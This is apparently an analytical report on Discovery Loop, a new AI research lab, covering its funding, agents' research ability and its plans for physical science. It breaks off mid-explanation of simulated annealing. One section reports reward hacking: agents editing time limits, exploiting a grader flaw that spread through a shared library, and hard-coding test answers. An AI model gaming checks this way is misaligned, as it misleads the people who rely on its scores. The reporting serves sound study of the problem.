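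Kaul made an exception for Discovery Loop partly because of Dean, whom the firm has known for many years. Kaul, who was co-leading the round, said he hadn't seen the founders' pitch deck. He also took the founders' departure as a sign of conviction, since people with their reputations had a lot to lose if the company failed. That is reasonable, but they also had a lot to gain. If the four kept 70% of a company worth $10 billion, their stakes would average $1.75 billion.

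Kaul also liked the type of problem, which he compared to the one AI coding companies work on. He thinks those companies are doing well because they can quickly find out whether the code works. He hopes Discovery Loop can get similarly quick answers in research and then run thousands or millions of further experiments. His examples were new materials for fusion reactor magnets, solar cells and batteries.

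### What the sceptics doubt

The obvious objection is that investors are paying for the founders' reputations. The company was weeks old when Business Insider reported the $10 billion valuation, and it still hasn't announced a product or any revenue. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, describes the company's commercial plans as undefined and adds that TechCrunch found few details about what it intends to sell.

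If buyers eventually paid 20 times annual revenue, a generous multiple for most businesses, Discovery Loop would need revenue of $500 million a year to be worth $10 billion and $2.5 billion a year to be worth $50 billion. Investors who bought in at those valuations would still have made no profit. Dean hasn't said whether any of the companies that have seen early results are paying for them.

A valuation based on the founders' reputations is also at risk if one of them leaves. Barret Zoph, who worked with Le on neural architecture search, later co-founded Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In January 2026, less than a year after the company's public launch, Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Discovery Loop's founders have worked together far longer, which makes an early split less likely.

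One of TBPN's hosts raised a different problem. If a small laboratory makes a breakthrough, a large one may soon recreate it and offer it to millions of business customers, leaving the small laboratory with little to sell except itself. Kaul agreed completely and said his firm had avoided such companies for this reason.

How well Kaul's argument applies to Discovery Loop depends on the phase of its plan. The company could patent a new battery material, and a competitor couldn't reproduce it simply by training a bigger model. But the company is starting with machine learning, where the large laboratories have more chips, more data and the same reasons to automate their research. Its early discoveries could be the easiest to copy. For Kaul's argument to hold, the company has to keep its methods better than those of the large laboratories or move into other fields before they catch up.

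### How the backers justify the risk

The lack of a product doesn't deter Kaul because a venture fund can lose only the money it invests, while a company like OpenAI can return a thousand times as much. He expects 60% or 70% of investments to fail and thinks a firm with fewer failures is taking too little risk. Kaul spoke before either valuation was reported, so he wasn't defending a particular price.

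When Vinod Khosla, the firm's founder, invested in OpenAI, he sent an apology letter to his fund's investors, which he later discussed with Fortune. OpenAI had no hit product at the time either. Investors are more likely to retell stories like this when the bet pays off.

This reasoning becomes weaker as the price rises. Suppose 65% of a fund's investments return nothing and the fund wants to triple its money, which is about the minimum Kaul says a fund's investors expect. The remaining 35% must then return 8.6 times their cost on average. To earn that return, an investor who bought into Discovery Loop at $11.2 billion post-money would need the company to reach about $96 billion, and one who bought in at $50 billion would need it to reach about $430 billion. Both figures would be higher if later rounds reduced the investor's share.

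A thousandfold return is even harder to imagine, because a company valued at $11.2 billion would have to reach $11.2 trillion, nearly three times Microsoft's value of almost $4 trillion that week. Kaul argues that companies can now reach higher valuations than before. Not long ago a $1 billion start-up was rare enough to be called a unicorn, and now many companies are worth over $1 trillion. Even so, investors who want a thousandfold return usually have to invest at a much lower valuation.

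Kaul's favourite deals look different from this one. He said Khosla Ventures paid about $5 million for a third of Rocket Lab, a space company that was worth perhaps $30 billion to $40 billion by 2026. A third of Discovery Loop would cost $3.3 billion at a $10 billion post-money valuation. Kaul prefers to own about 20% of a company and help build it, and he said he would bet against a fund that put more than half its money into large rounds with many investors at valuations of tens of billions. He thought Discovery Loop justified a portion of the fund because he couldn't turn Dean down. A round at $50 billion would look much more like the deals he criticises.

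Kaul was equally skeptical that a large company would rescue the investors through an acqui-hire, a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. He cited the coding company Windsurf and the data company Scale AI as cases in which investors received far less than the headline price. That leaves Discovery Loop's backers relying on the company to become a large business in its own right.

### Comparison with other new AI companies

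Large first rounds have become fairly common for companies founded by well-known AI researchers. Five of them give a sense of the prices:

- Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce, works on AI that improves itself, so its aims are the closest to Discovery Loop's.
- Ineffable Intelligence is the London company of David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It wants to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience.
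- AMI Labs, co-founded by LeCun after he left Meta, develops models that learn how the physical world behaves.
- Reflection AI, founded by the former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, builds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- Thinking Machines, Murati's company, builds AI models and tools for customising them.

| Company | Round | Valuation | New investors' share |
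|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | 14–17% |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion, October 2025 | $8 billion | 20–25% |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion pre-money | 23% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | $5.1 billion post-money | 22% |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, May 2026 | $4.65 billion post-money | 14% |
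| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Undisclosed; about $10 billion reported | 11–12% at $10 billion |

The ranges allow for a valuation being either pre-money or post-money. Each round except Reflection AI's was the first big one the company announced.

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round is therefore large but not extraordinary for this group. Stanciuc compares it with that of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion four months after its founding, at about the same age as Discovery Loop in December. The reported valuations are more unusual. At $10 billion, Discovery Loop would have been worth about twice as much as Ineffable Intelligence or Recursive Superintelligence, and its investors would have received a smaller share than those in any of the other five rounds. At $50 billion, their share would have been about a sixth of the smallest share in those rounds, which is another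 reason to doubt that the seed round took place at that valuation.

A fivefold jump between rounds is possible, though. Reflection AI's valuation rose almost fifteenfold in 2025, from $545 million in March to $8 billion in October. Investors seem willing to raise their estimates very quickly when they think a young lab could become one of the leaders.

### How often companies got the price they asked for

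In their first large rounds, four of these companies roughly matched or beat the valuations the press had reported beforehand. AMI Labs was seeking a valuation of about €3 billion (roughly $3.5 billion) in December 2025, and got it three months later while raising about twice as much money as first reported. Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence each reportedly sought $4 billion pre-money, and subtracting the new money from their final valuations gives that figure for both. Thinking Machines sought at least $10 billion in the spring of 2025 and got $12 billion.

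These cases make the reported $10 billion figure for Discovery Loop's seed round fairly believable, but they are weaker evidence for the $50 billion figure. Journalists often hear about a first round when the lead investor has nearly agreed to it, and talks that fail early may never be reported, so the reported cases probably make success look more common than it is.

Thinking Machines' next round is the best comparison for the $50 billion valuation because it had the same target. In November 2025 the company was in early talks to raise money at about $50 billion, more than four times its July valuation, according to OODA Loop's *Murati's Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*. Some people familiar with the talks thought the valuation could reach $55 billion or $60 billion.

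No such round followed in the next few months. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that the investment firm Accel was in talks to lead a $1 billion round at $40 billion. By mid-November Thinking Machines was close to raising $5 billion at about $45 billion post-money, or $40 billion pre-money. FutureSearch describes this round as closed, but the headline it cites describes the company as "closing in on" the money. So after a year, Thinking Machines had come within about 10% of its $50 billion target, or 20% if that figure was pre-money.

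FutureSearch used this example to argue that asking prices generally fall before a deal closes. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and the four first rounds are evidence against it. But the example is a good reason to be cautious about a very high early target, especially for a company with no product on sale.

FutureSearch forecast a median post-money valuation of $25 billion for Discovery Loop's first priced round led by an investor other than Alphabet, if the company announces one by the end of 2027. It put the chance of $50 billion or more at about one in four, and the chance that nobody reports a qualifying round at about one in five. The seed round might itself count if someone reliably reports its price, so the $25 billion median falls between a seed round at around $10 billion and a later round that could value the company at several times as much.

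## Can AI systems choose and judge experiments?

Quoc Le concedes that today's models are weak at proposing new ideas worth trying, so people will share that job with AI at first. Liu reports that the company hopes to automate more of it later.

When an experiment ends, an agent also has to judge whether the result is real progress. A wrong judgement can waste much more compute than one experiment on a poor idea, because later experiments build on every change the loop accepts.

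### Where the ideas come from

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first direct comparison of research ideas from AI and from experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, 49 of whom wrote proposals on set topics. A language model wrote proposals on the same topics, and a model then put every proposal into the same style so that reviewers couldn't easily guess its source. The reviewers rated the AI's proposals higher for novelty (5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' proposals) but slightly lower for feasibility.

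The model produced about 4,000 ideas per topic to find its best ones, but only about 200 were distinct. A company that runs 1,000 experiments at once could easily use most of its chips to test the same few ideas.

In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers had 43 experts each carry out a randomly assigned proposal from either an AI or a human. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared.

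These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The drop is more interesting because it suggests that an idea's appeal on paper doesn't predict very well how it will turn out. That favors running many experiments, as Discovery Loop wants to do, over letting a model pick the best ideas from descriptions alone.

OpenAI interviewed its own staff for a report in November. When asked about a sample of ideas from the work on its model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The staff still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Le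 made his concession in the summer, and it may already be less true.

### AlphaEvolve and the use of a good evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the best example of an experimental loop that produced useful results. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes an evaluator that returns a score. The system then picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration and asks Gemini for changes to the code. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. If the score is good enough, the program goes into the database for later attempts to build on.

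The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop any program that fails them, which leaves more compute for promising ones. The database keeps a varied set of good programs as well as the top scorer, so the search is less likely to get stuck on small variations of one idea.

In the white paper on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues reported that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. They also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

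Some of the results were directly useful to Google. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres. DeepMind scored candidate rules in a simulator, tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search, and then measured its effect after Google deployed it. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Another change made an important component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1%.

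People chose all these problems and wrote the evaluators. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. The results support Discovery Loop's claim about learning loops with measurable outcomes, at least for software and some mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can decide what to measure.

### The AI Scientist

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to automate much more of the research process. Its system, the AI Scientist, started from a small working program. A language model proposed ideas, searched for similar papers, edited the code, ran experiments and wrote a paper on the results, which cost about $15 per paper. Another model then reviewed the paper by the standards of a leading machine learning conference.

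The reviews were mostly unfavourable. According to *AI Agents for AI Research*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the average score was 4.05 or lower for every model and type of experiment, where 4 means borderline rejection. The best papers, from Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 6, a weak acceptance. Most experiments used small networks and artificial data.

Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the system independently and published a critique in 2025. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also labelled well-known techniques as novel, because it used only simple keyword searches to compare its ideas with the literature. One experiment meant to save energy improved accuracy but used more compute, and the system reported it as a success. Some of the papers contained made-up numbers or placeholder text. Beel and colleagues still thought it remarkable that a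 system could produce a complete paper for so little money.

The second version of Sakana's system, in April 2025, no longer needed a starting program for each topic. It explored a tree of experiments, trying several variations on each promising result. With the organisers' permission, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One, which reported a method that had failed to help, got an average score of 6.33. That was enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew the paper as planned.

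It was a real advance in less than a year, but people still made one of the most important judgements, which was deciding which results deserved attention. Sakana's staff had read through the system's papers and picked the three they thought best. Workshops also accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

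### How well agents did research in 2026

Agents have improved since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Some of the increase may be due to researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

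Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Dean's example of a result that arrives at two in the morning is close to the kind of work agents do well. Writing the fast and reliable software that Discovery Loop needs for its own systems looks harder.

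Whether 46% is good enough for an automated loop depends mostly on the evaluator. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can start. With one attempt at each task, an agent would finish the project about 0.04% of the time. If an evaluator reliably recognises failure and the agent gets up to five independent attempts at each task, its chance of success on each rises to about 95%, and its chance of finishing the project to about 62%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that doesn't understand a task will often fail in the same way five times. But the example shows why a company with plenty of compute might care more about detecting failed attempts than about making each attempt more likely to succeed.

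OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless considered that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, but a system that fully automates the experimental loop would have to do more.

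Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, so it was partly rating its own contribution.

Results have been less encouraging in tests of open-ended research, where nobody specifies the steps or the exact goal. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an evaluation from August 2026, concludes that such work is still challenging for the best agents. The researchers call their findings tentative and plan to use a larger sample and newer models. Because they are known for taking a side in the debate about rapid AI self-improvement, they recruited collaborators with other views and published the disagreements.

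Agents also seem to benefit less from extra time than people do. According to *Beyond hill climbing*, an investor's essay from Air Street Press, agents working on open problems improve early and then stall, while human experts keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours. Today's agents would do far better on those tasks. If they still stall, but later, a loop needs somebody to notice when it has stopped making progress and give it a new direction.

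### When luck looks like progress

The more experiments a loop runs, the better its luckiest result will look. The figure of 3.2 standard deviations for the best of 1,000 worthless changes, in the earlier example of parallel runs, comes from the normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one worthless change scores less than z standard deviations above the average. The probability that all 1,000 do so is

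Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which equals one half when z is about 3.2. With 20,000 changes, z rises to about 4.0. So twenty times as many experiments make the luckiest result look only a quarter better, but a researcher who usually runs ten experiments and trusts anything above three standard deviations would accept it without much thought.

Real searches contain some useful changes, which makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the true effects of the 1,000 changes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around zero, and that random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The top scorer will look about 0.72 points better than the original program. On average its true improvement will be only a fifth of that, about 0.14 points. The expected share is

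0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2.

If the company instead reruns the top 20 changes 50 times each and picks the one with the best average, the expected true improvement nearly doubles, to about 0.27 points. The retest takes as much computing as the original search.

Repeated runs don't remove all the luck, though, because some of it comes from the test data. Suppose two versions of the MRI model disagree on 2% of 10,000 test scans. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 0.14 points just from the choice of scans. A design that happens to suit those scans will keep looking good however many times the company retrains it. To check whether the design is really better, the company needs to test it on fresh scans. Agents must not see those results while they are still searching, or they will gradually start selecting designs that suit the fresh scans too.

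Human researchers have reused test sets carelessly for years, with surprisingly little harm. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had repeatedly used to compare models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder, rather than to repeated use of the old test sets.

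That is reassuring for a laboratory that tests a few hundred designs. An automated loop can test thousands in a week and choose between them based on tiny differences in score, so it runs a much greater risk of overfitting to the test set than those researchers did.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also raise its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, when one of The AI Scientist's experiments hit its time limit in 2024, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

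The problem gets worse when agents share their work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents collaborate on 71 open mathematics problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. This raised the score to 100%, which would have looked like a sudden breakthrough to anyone who didn't check the solutions.

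In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how this happens, with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions banned writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected.

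Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's latest code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

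The record had an even stronger effect once it contained a cheat. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after earlier cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the code, and 59 of 172 (about a third) cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

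Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much, and many cited the label in their written reasoning. Agents can also see working code in the record, while every honest attempt fails. That would explain why so many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In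 a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary research, where agents can usually improve a score honestly. Vaid's test was faulty, so agents could pass it only by cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

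Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Opus 5.5's result doesn't show that Claude models are safe in general.

This is difficult for a company like Discovery Loop because its agents need shared records to know what others have tried, including what failed. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the other agents before then. Vaid also proposes studying whether it helps to delete rejected cheats from the record. Deleting every failure would make agents repeat each other's mistakes, but the company could keep a short description of a rejected attempt and hide its code.

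### What 5,000 loops and a tenfold gain could mean

Dean's December claims of more than 5,000 improvement loops and at least tenfold productivity per person are plausible, but neither shows that the company's agents choose or judge experiments well.

The number of loops depends on what the company counts as one. Zoph and Le's 2016 neural architecture search, which trained 12,800 networks, could count as a single loop, and so could an agent's hour-long attempt to speed up one function. If the company had run about 20 loops at a time since early August, 5,000 loops would have averaged 11 hours each. The true average could be quite different, since the company had only its founders at the start and probably ran more loops as it grew.

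The number of accepted improvements would be more informative, as long as the company retested them. If none of the 5,000 loops had found anything useful, and the company accepted every result that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would still have recorded about 250 improvements.

In its September report, OpenAI cautions that its own similar counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI also pointed out that as agents take over the easy work, the tasks they can't do become the bottleneck.

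The tenfold figure has a similar problem. The unnamed metrics behind it could be lines of code, experiments, completed tasks or improvements in a model for a given amount of compute. Dean also writes that the company runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". If an organisation with 430 people runs as many experiments as Discovery Loop does with 43, Discovery Loop is ten times as productive by that measure, even if its experiments are no more useful.

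The baseline is also missing. "Elsewhere" might mean Google before it had good coding agents, or Google last summer. Compared with most laboratories, Discovery Loop has unusually good staff, new software with no old customers to support, and a great deal of money to spend on compute for each person. Any of these could raise output per person, whatever its agents contribute. To credit the automated loop with the gain, the company would have to compare itself with a similar team without the loop.

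Evidence from other laboratories points to smaller gains, though on different measures. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is based on a hypothetical choice and assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount. The respondents also worked for a large company, where coordination takes up time that agents may not save.

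A closer comparison is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is consistent with Dean's claim, since a company could produce ten times as many experiments per person and still improve its models only twice as fast. Later experiments may bring smaller gains, and compute may be the limit. But the estimate suggests that people shouldn't expect progress to increase as much as the number of experiments.

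### What would be a convincing test

METR's assessment also shows what an outside test of Discovery Loop might involve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. They used the rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 as a baseline for judging whether progress had become faster. Discovery Loop is too young to have such a baseline and would need to create one by running experiments with and without automation.

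Even with this much access, the answer was uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Discovery Loop would have the same reason to keep its best results secret.

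People's estimates of their own speed can't settle whether AI helps them work faster. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers work on 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Coding agents are far better now and would probably speed the same developers up, but the error in their estimates is a good reason to measure the effect.

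To test how well agents choose experiments, Discovery Loop could collect 1,000 ideas from its agents and 1,000 from its researchers, run them all with the same compute and retest the winners on fresh data. It could add 1,000 random variations of the existing code as a control, since 1,000 attempts of any kind might turn up something. If 10% of the agents' ideas and 5% of the researchers' led to real improvements, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 ideas from each, it would be about 1.3 times, which could easily be luck. Discovery Loop could run a trial this large because it has already run 5,000 loops, while a laboratory with a few dozen human researchers could hardly do so.

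Testing the system's judgement requires known mistakes, so outside evaluators could secretly plant 100 flawed results in the company's records, such as scores from models that had seen the test data during training, along with 100 sound ones. They would count how many flawed results the system caught and how many sound ones it rejected. They should also look at what other agents did after reading the flawed results, because Vaid's experiments suggest that a flawed result can do damage even after a reviewer has rejected it.

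## Does the method carry over from software to physical science?

The founders expect the experimental loop to extend from software to chips, drugs, materials and clean energy. In December Dean wrote that agents were already working on "subproblems for future directions", but he reported no laboratory results.

### Why the founders expect it to work

Dean has seen one method spread across separate fields before. At Stanford in August, he recalled that computer vision, speech recognition and language processing each used to have their own techniques, according to 虎嗅. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, let researchers use the same kind of learning for images, sound and text. Dean said a fairly simple speech model, once it was large enough, improved results almost as much as the whole field had in the previous 20 years.

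The founders also hope for models with expert knowledge of many fields, which might help with tasks such as battery design. A new electrolyte that makes a battery charge faster could also make it swell, catch fire more easily or cost too much to manufacture. A chemist, a safety engineer and a factory manager might need weeks to work through these problems together. A model that was fairly good at all three subjects could screen out many bad proposals before anyone mixed a sample. But its training data would come mostly from published work, and laboratories seldom publish failed recipes.

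Some AI systems have already changed laboratory science. Kohli (2026), an essay by Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, cites AlphaFold and GNoME, a system that predicts stable new crystals. AlphaFold is the stronger example, because it often gives biologists a protein structure in minutes, when working one out by experiment could take months. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had collected over half a century, and a regular blind contest compared its predictions with unpublished structures. Few other problems in physical science have so much data and such a clear test.

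### Amdahl's law

Physical experiments are often slow for reasons that automation can't remove. Cells take time to divide, and a furnace takes hours to heat and cool a sample. If a battery takes four hours to charge and discharge, 1,000 cycles take five and a half months.

These experiments also tend to cost more. In the earlier example of parallel runs, 20,000 machine learning experiments used $1.92 million of compute, or $96 each. If it cost $1,000 to make and test one sample of a material, 20,000 samples would cost $20 million. Many physical experiments also can't be scored quickly. For example, doctors can't tell after a week whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease.

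Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the general problem in 1967. He was writing about computers with many processors, but his reasoning applies to any project in which only part of the work gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose automation makes 60% of a 100-day project a hundred times faster. The other work still takes 40 days and the automated part takes 0.6 days, so the project takes 40.6 days and is about 2.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast automation would save only the remaining 0.6 days.

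Drug development is a harder case. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of which are spent on clinical trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, the drug would still take six years, so development would be at most 1.67 times as fast.

Dean's long-term goal is to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive. To finish a single project 20 times faster, a company would have to automate the work that took up at least 95% of the original time, or at least 98% to finish 50 times faster. A small team could also become more productive by running 20 projects at once, even if each still takes six years, but it would need enough money and patients for 20 sets of trials.

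### Fewer failures and faster tests

The calculation for drugs leaves out the failure rate. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, so choosing better candidates could save more time than searching faster. pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company* reports that drug companies are quickly adopting AI-guided laboratory loops to improve that choice. The companies use the loops to check a drug's target, the molecule it acts on in the body, before any candidate enters trials.

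Suppose every candidate drug needs four years of work before trials, and that a failed drug spends three years in trials and a successful one six. If one in ten succeeds, the ten candidates behind each approved drug take a total of 40 years of early work and 33 years of trials. Eliminating the early work cuts the total from 73 years to 33. If the success rate also doubles, the total falls to 18 years, about a quarter of the original, but the approved drug still spends six years in trials.

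There is good evidence that knowing more about a drug's target helps. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trials to the market if human genetic evidence supported their targets. The record of AI-discovered drugs is less clear. In another 2024 study, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. The phase 2 rate is close to the usual one, though ten drugs are too few to rule out an improvement.

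The six years of trials may not be fixed either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that trials limit how quickly AI can improve medicine, but they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

The first Covid-19 vaccines show how fast testing can be under favourable conditions. In 2020 BioNTech and Pfizer went from the virus's published genome to emergency authorisation in the United States in eleven months. They enrolled about 43,000 people in their main trial while the disease was spreading rapidly, so within four months they had recorded 170 cases, 162 of them among people who got the placebo. Trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks take much longer to produce enough evidence.

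Sometimes researchers can predict the result of a slow test from its early data. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues looked for ways to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out. They trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles, and an algorithm used the predictions to choose what to test next. They found good charging schedules among 224 candidates in 16 days, while testing every candidate to the end would have taken more than 500 days. This works only if the early predictions are reliable, and researchers have argued for years about whether they are in some of the founders' work.

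### AlphaChip, the founders' closest precedent

Discovery Loop lists AlphaChip among the founders' achievements. Dean and Le co-authored the 2021 Nature paper that introduced this system, which uses a learning loop to help design physical chips.

AlphaChip does one step of chip design, called macro placement. A macro is a large ready-made component, such as a block of memory, and one section of a chip can contain hundreds. Engineers have to place the macros before they can place the much smaller standard cells and connect everything with wires. A poor layout has longer wires, which make the chip slower and increase its power use.

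AlphaChip divides the area into a grid and places one macro at a time. Another program then arranges groups of standard cells around the macros, roughly as if springs connected them. AlphaChip then scores the layout. With the weights that outside researchers later used, partly on the advice of Google engineers, the formula is

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how many wires have to share the same space. The reward is the negative of the cost. A neural network learns by trial and error which choices lead to a high reward, as in Zoph and Le's architecture search.

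Engineers ultimately care about the finished chip's speed, power use and area. To estimate those properly, they have to complete the placement and wiring in a commercial design program. That would take far too long for every layout the network tries, so AlphaChip uses a cost function that is quick to compute instead.

In the Nature paper, the researchers first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 sections, or "blocks", of Google chips to help it work faster on blocks it had never seen. They reported that in under six hours the system could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on all the important measures, a job that could take people months.

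### The failed replications and Google's reply

In 2022 a group at Google wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it. Simulated annealing starts with some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

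e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At first the search can therefore get out of a mediocre layout by making it temporarily worse. Later it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

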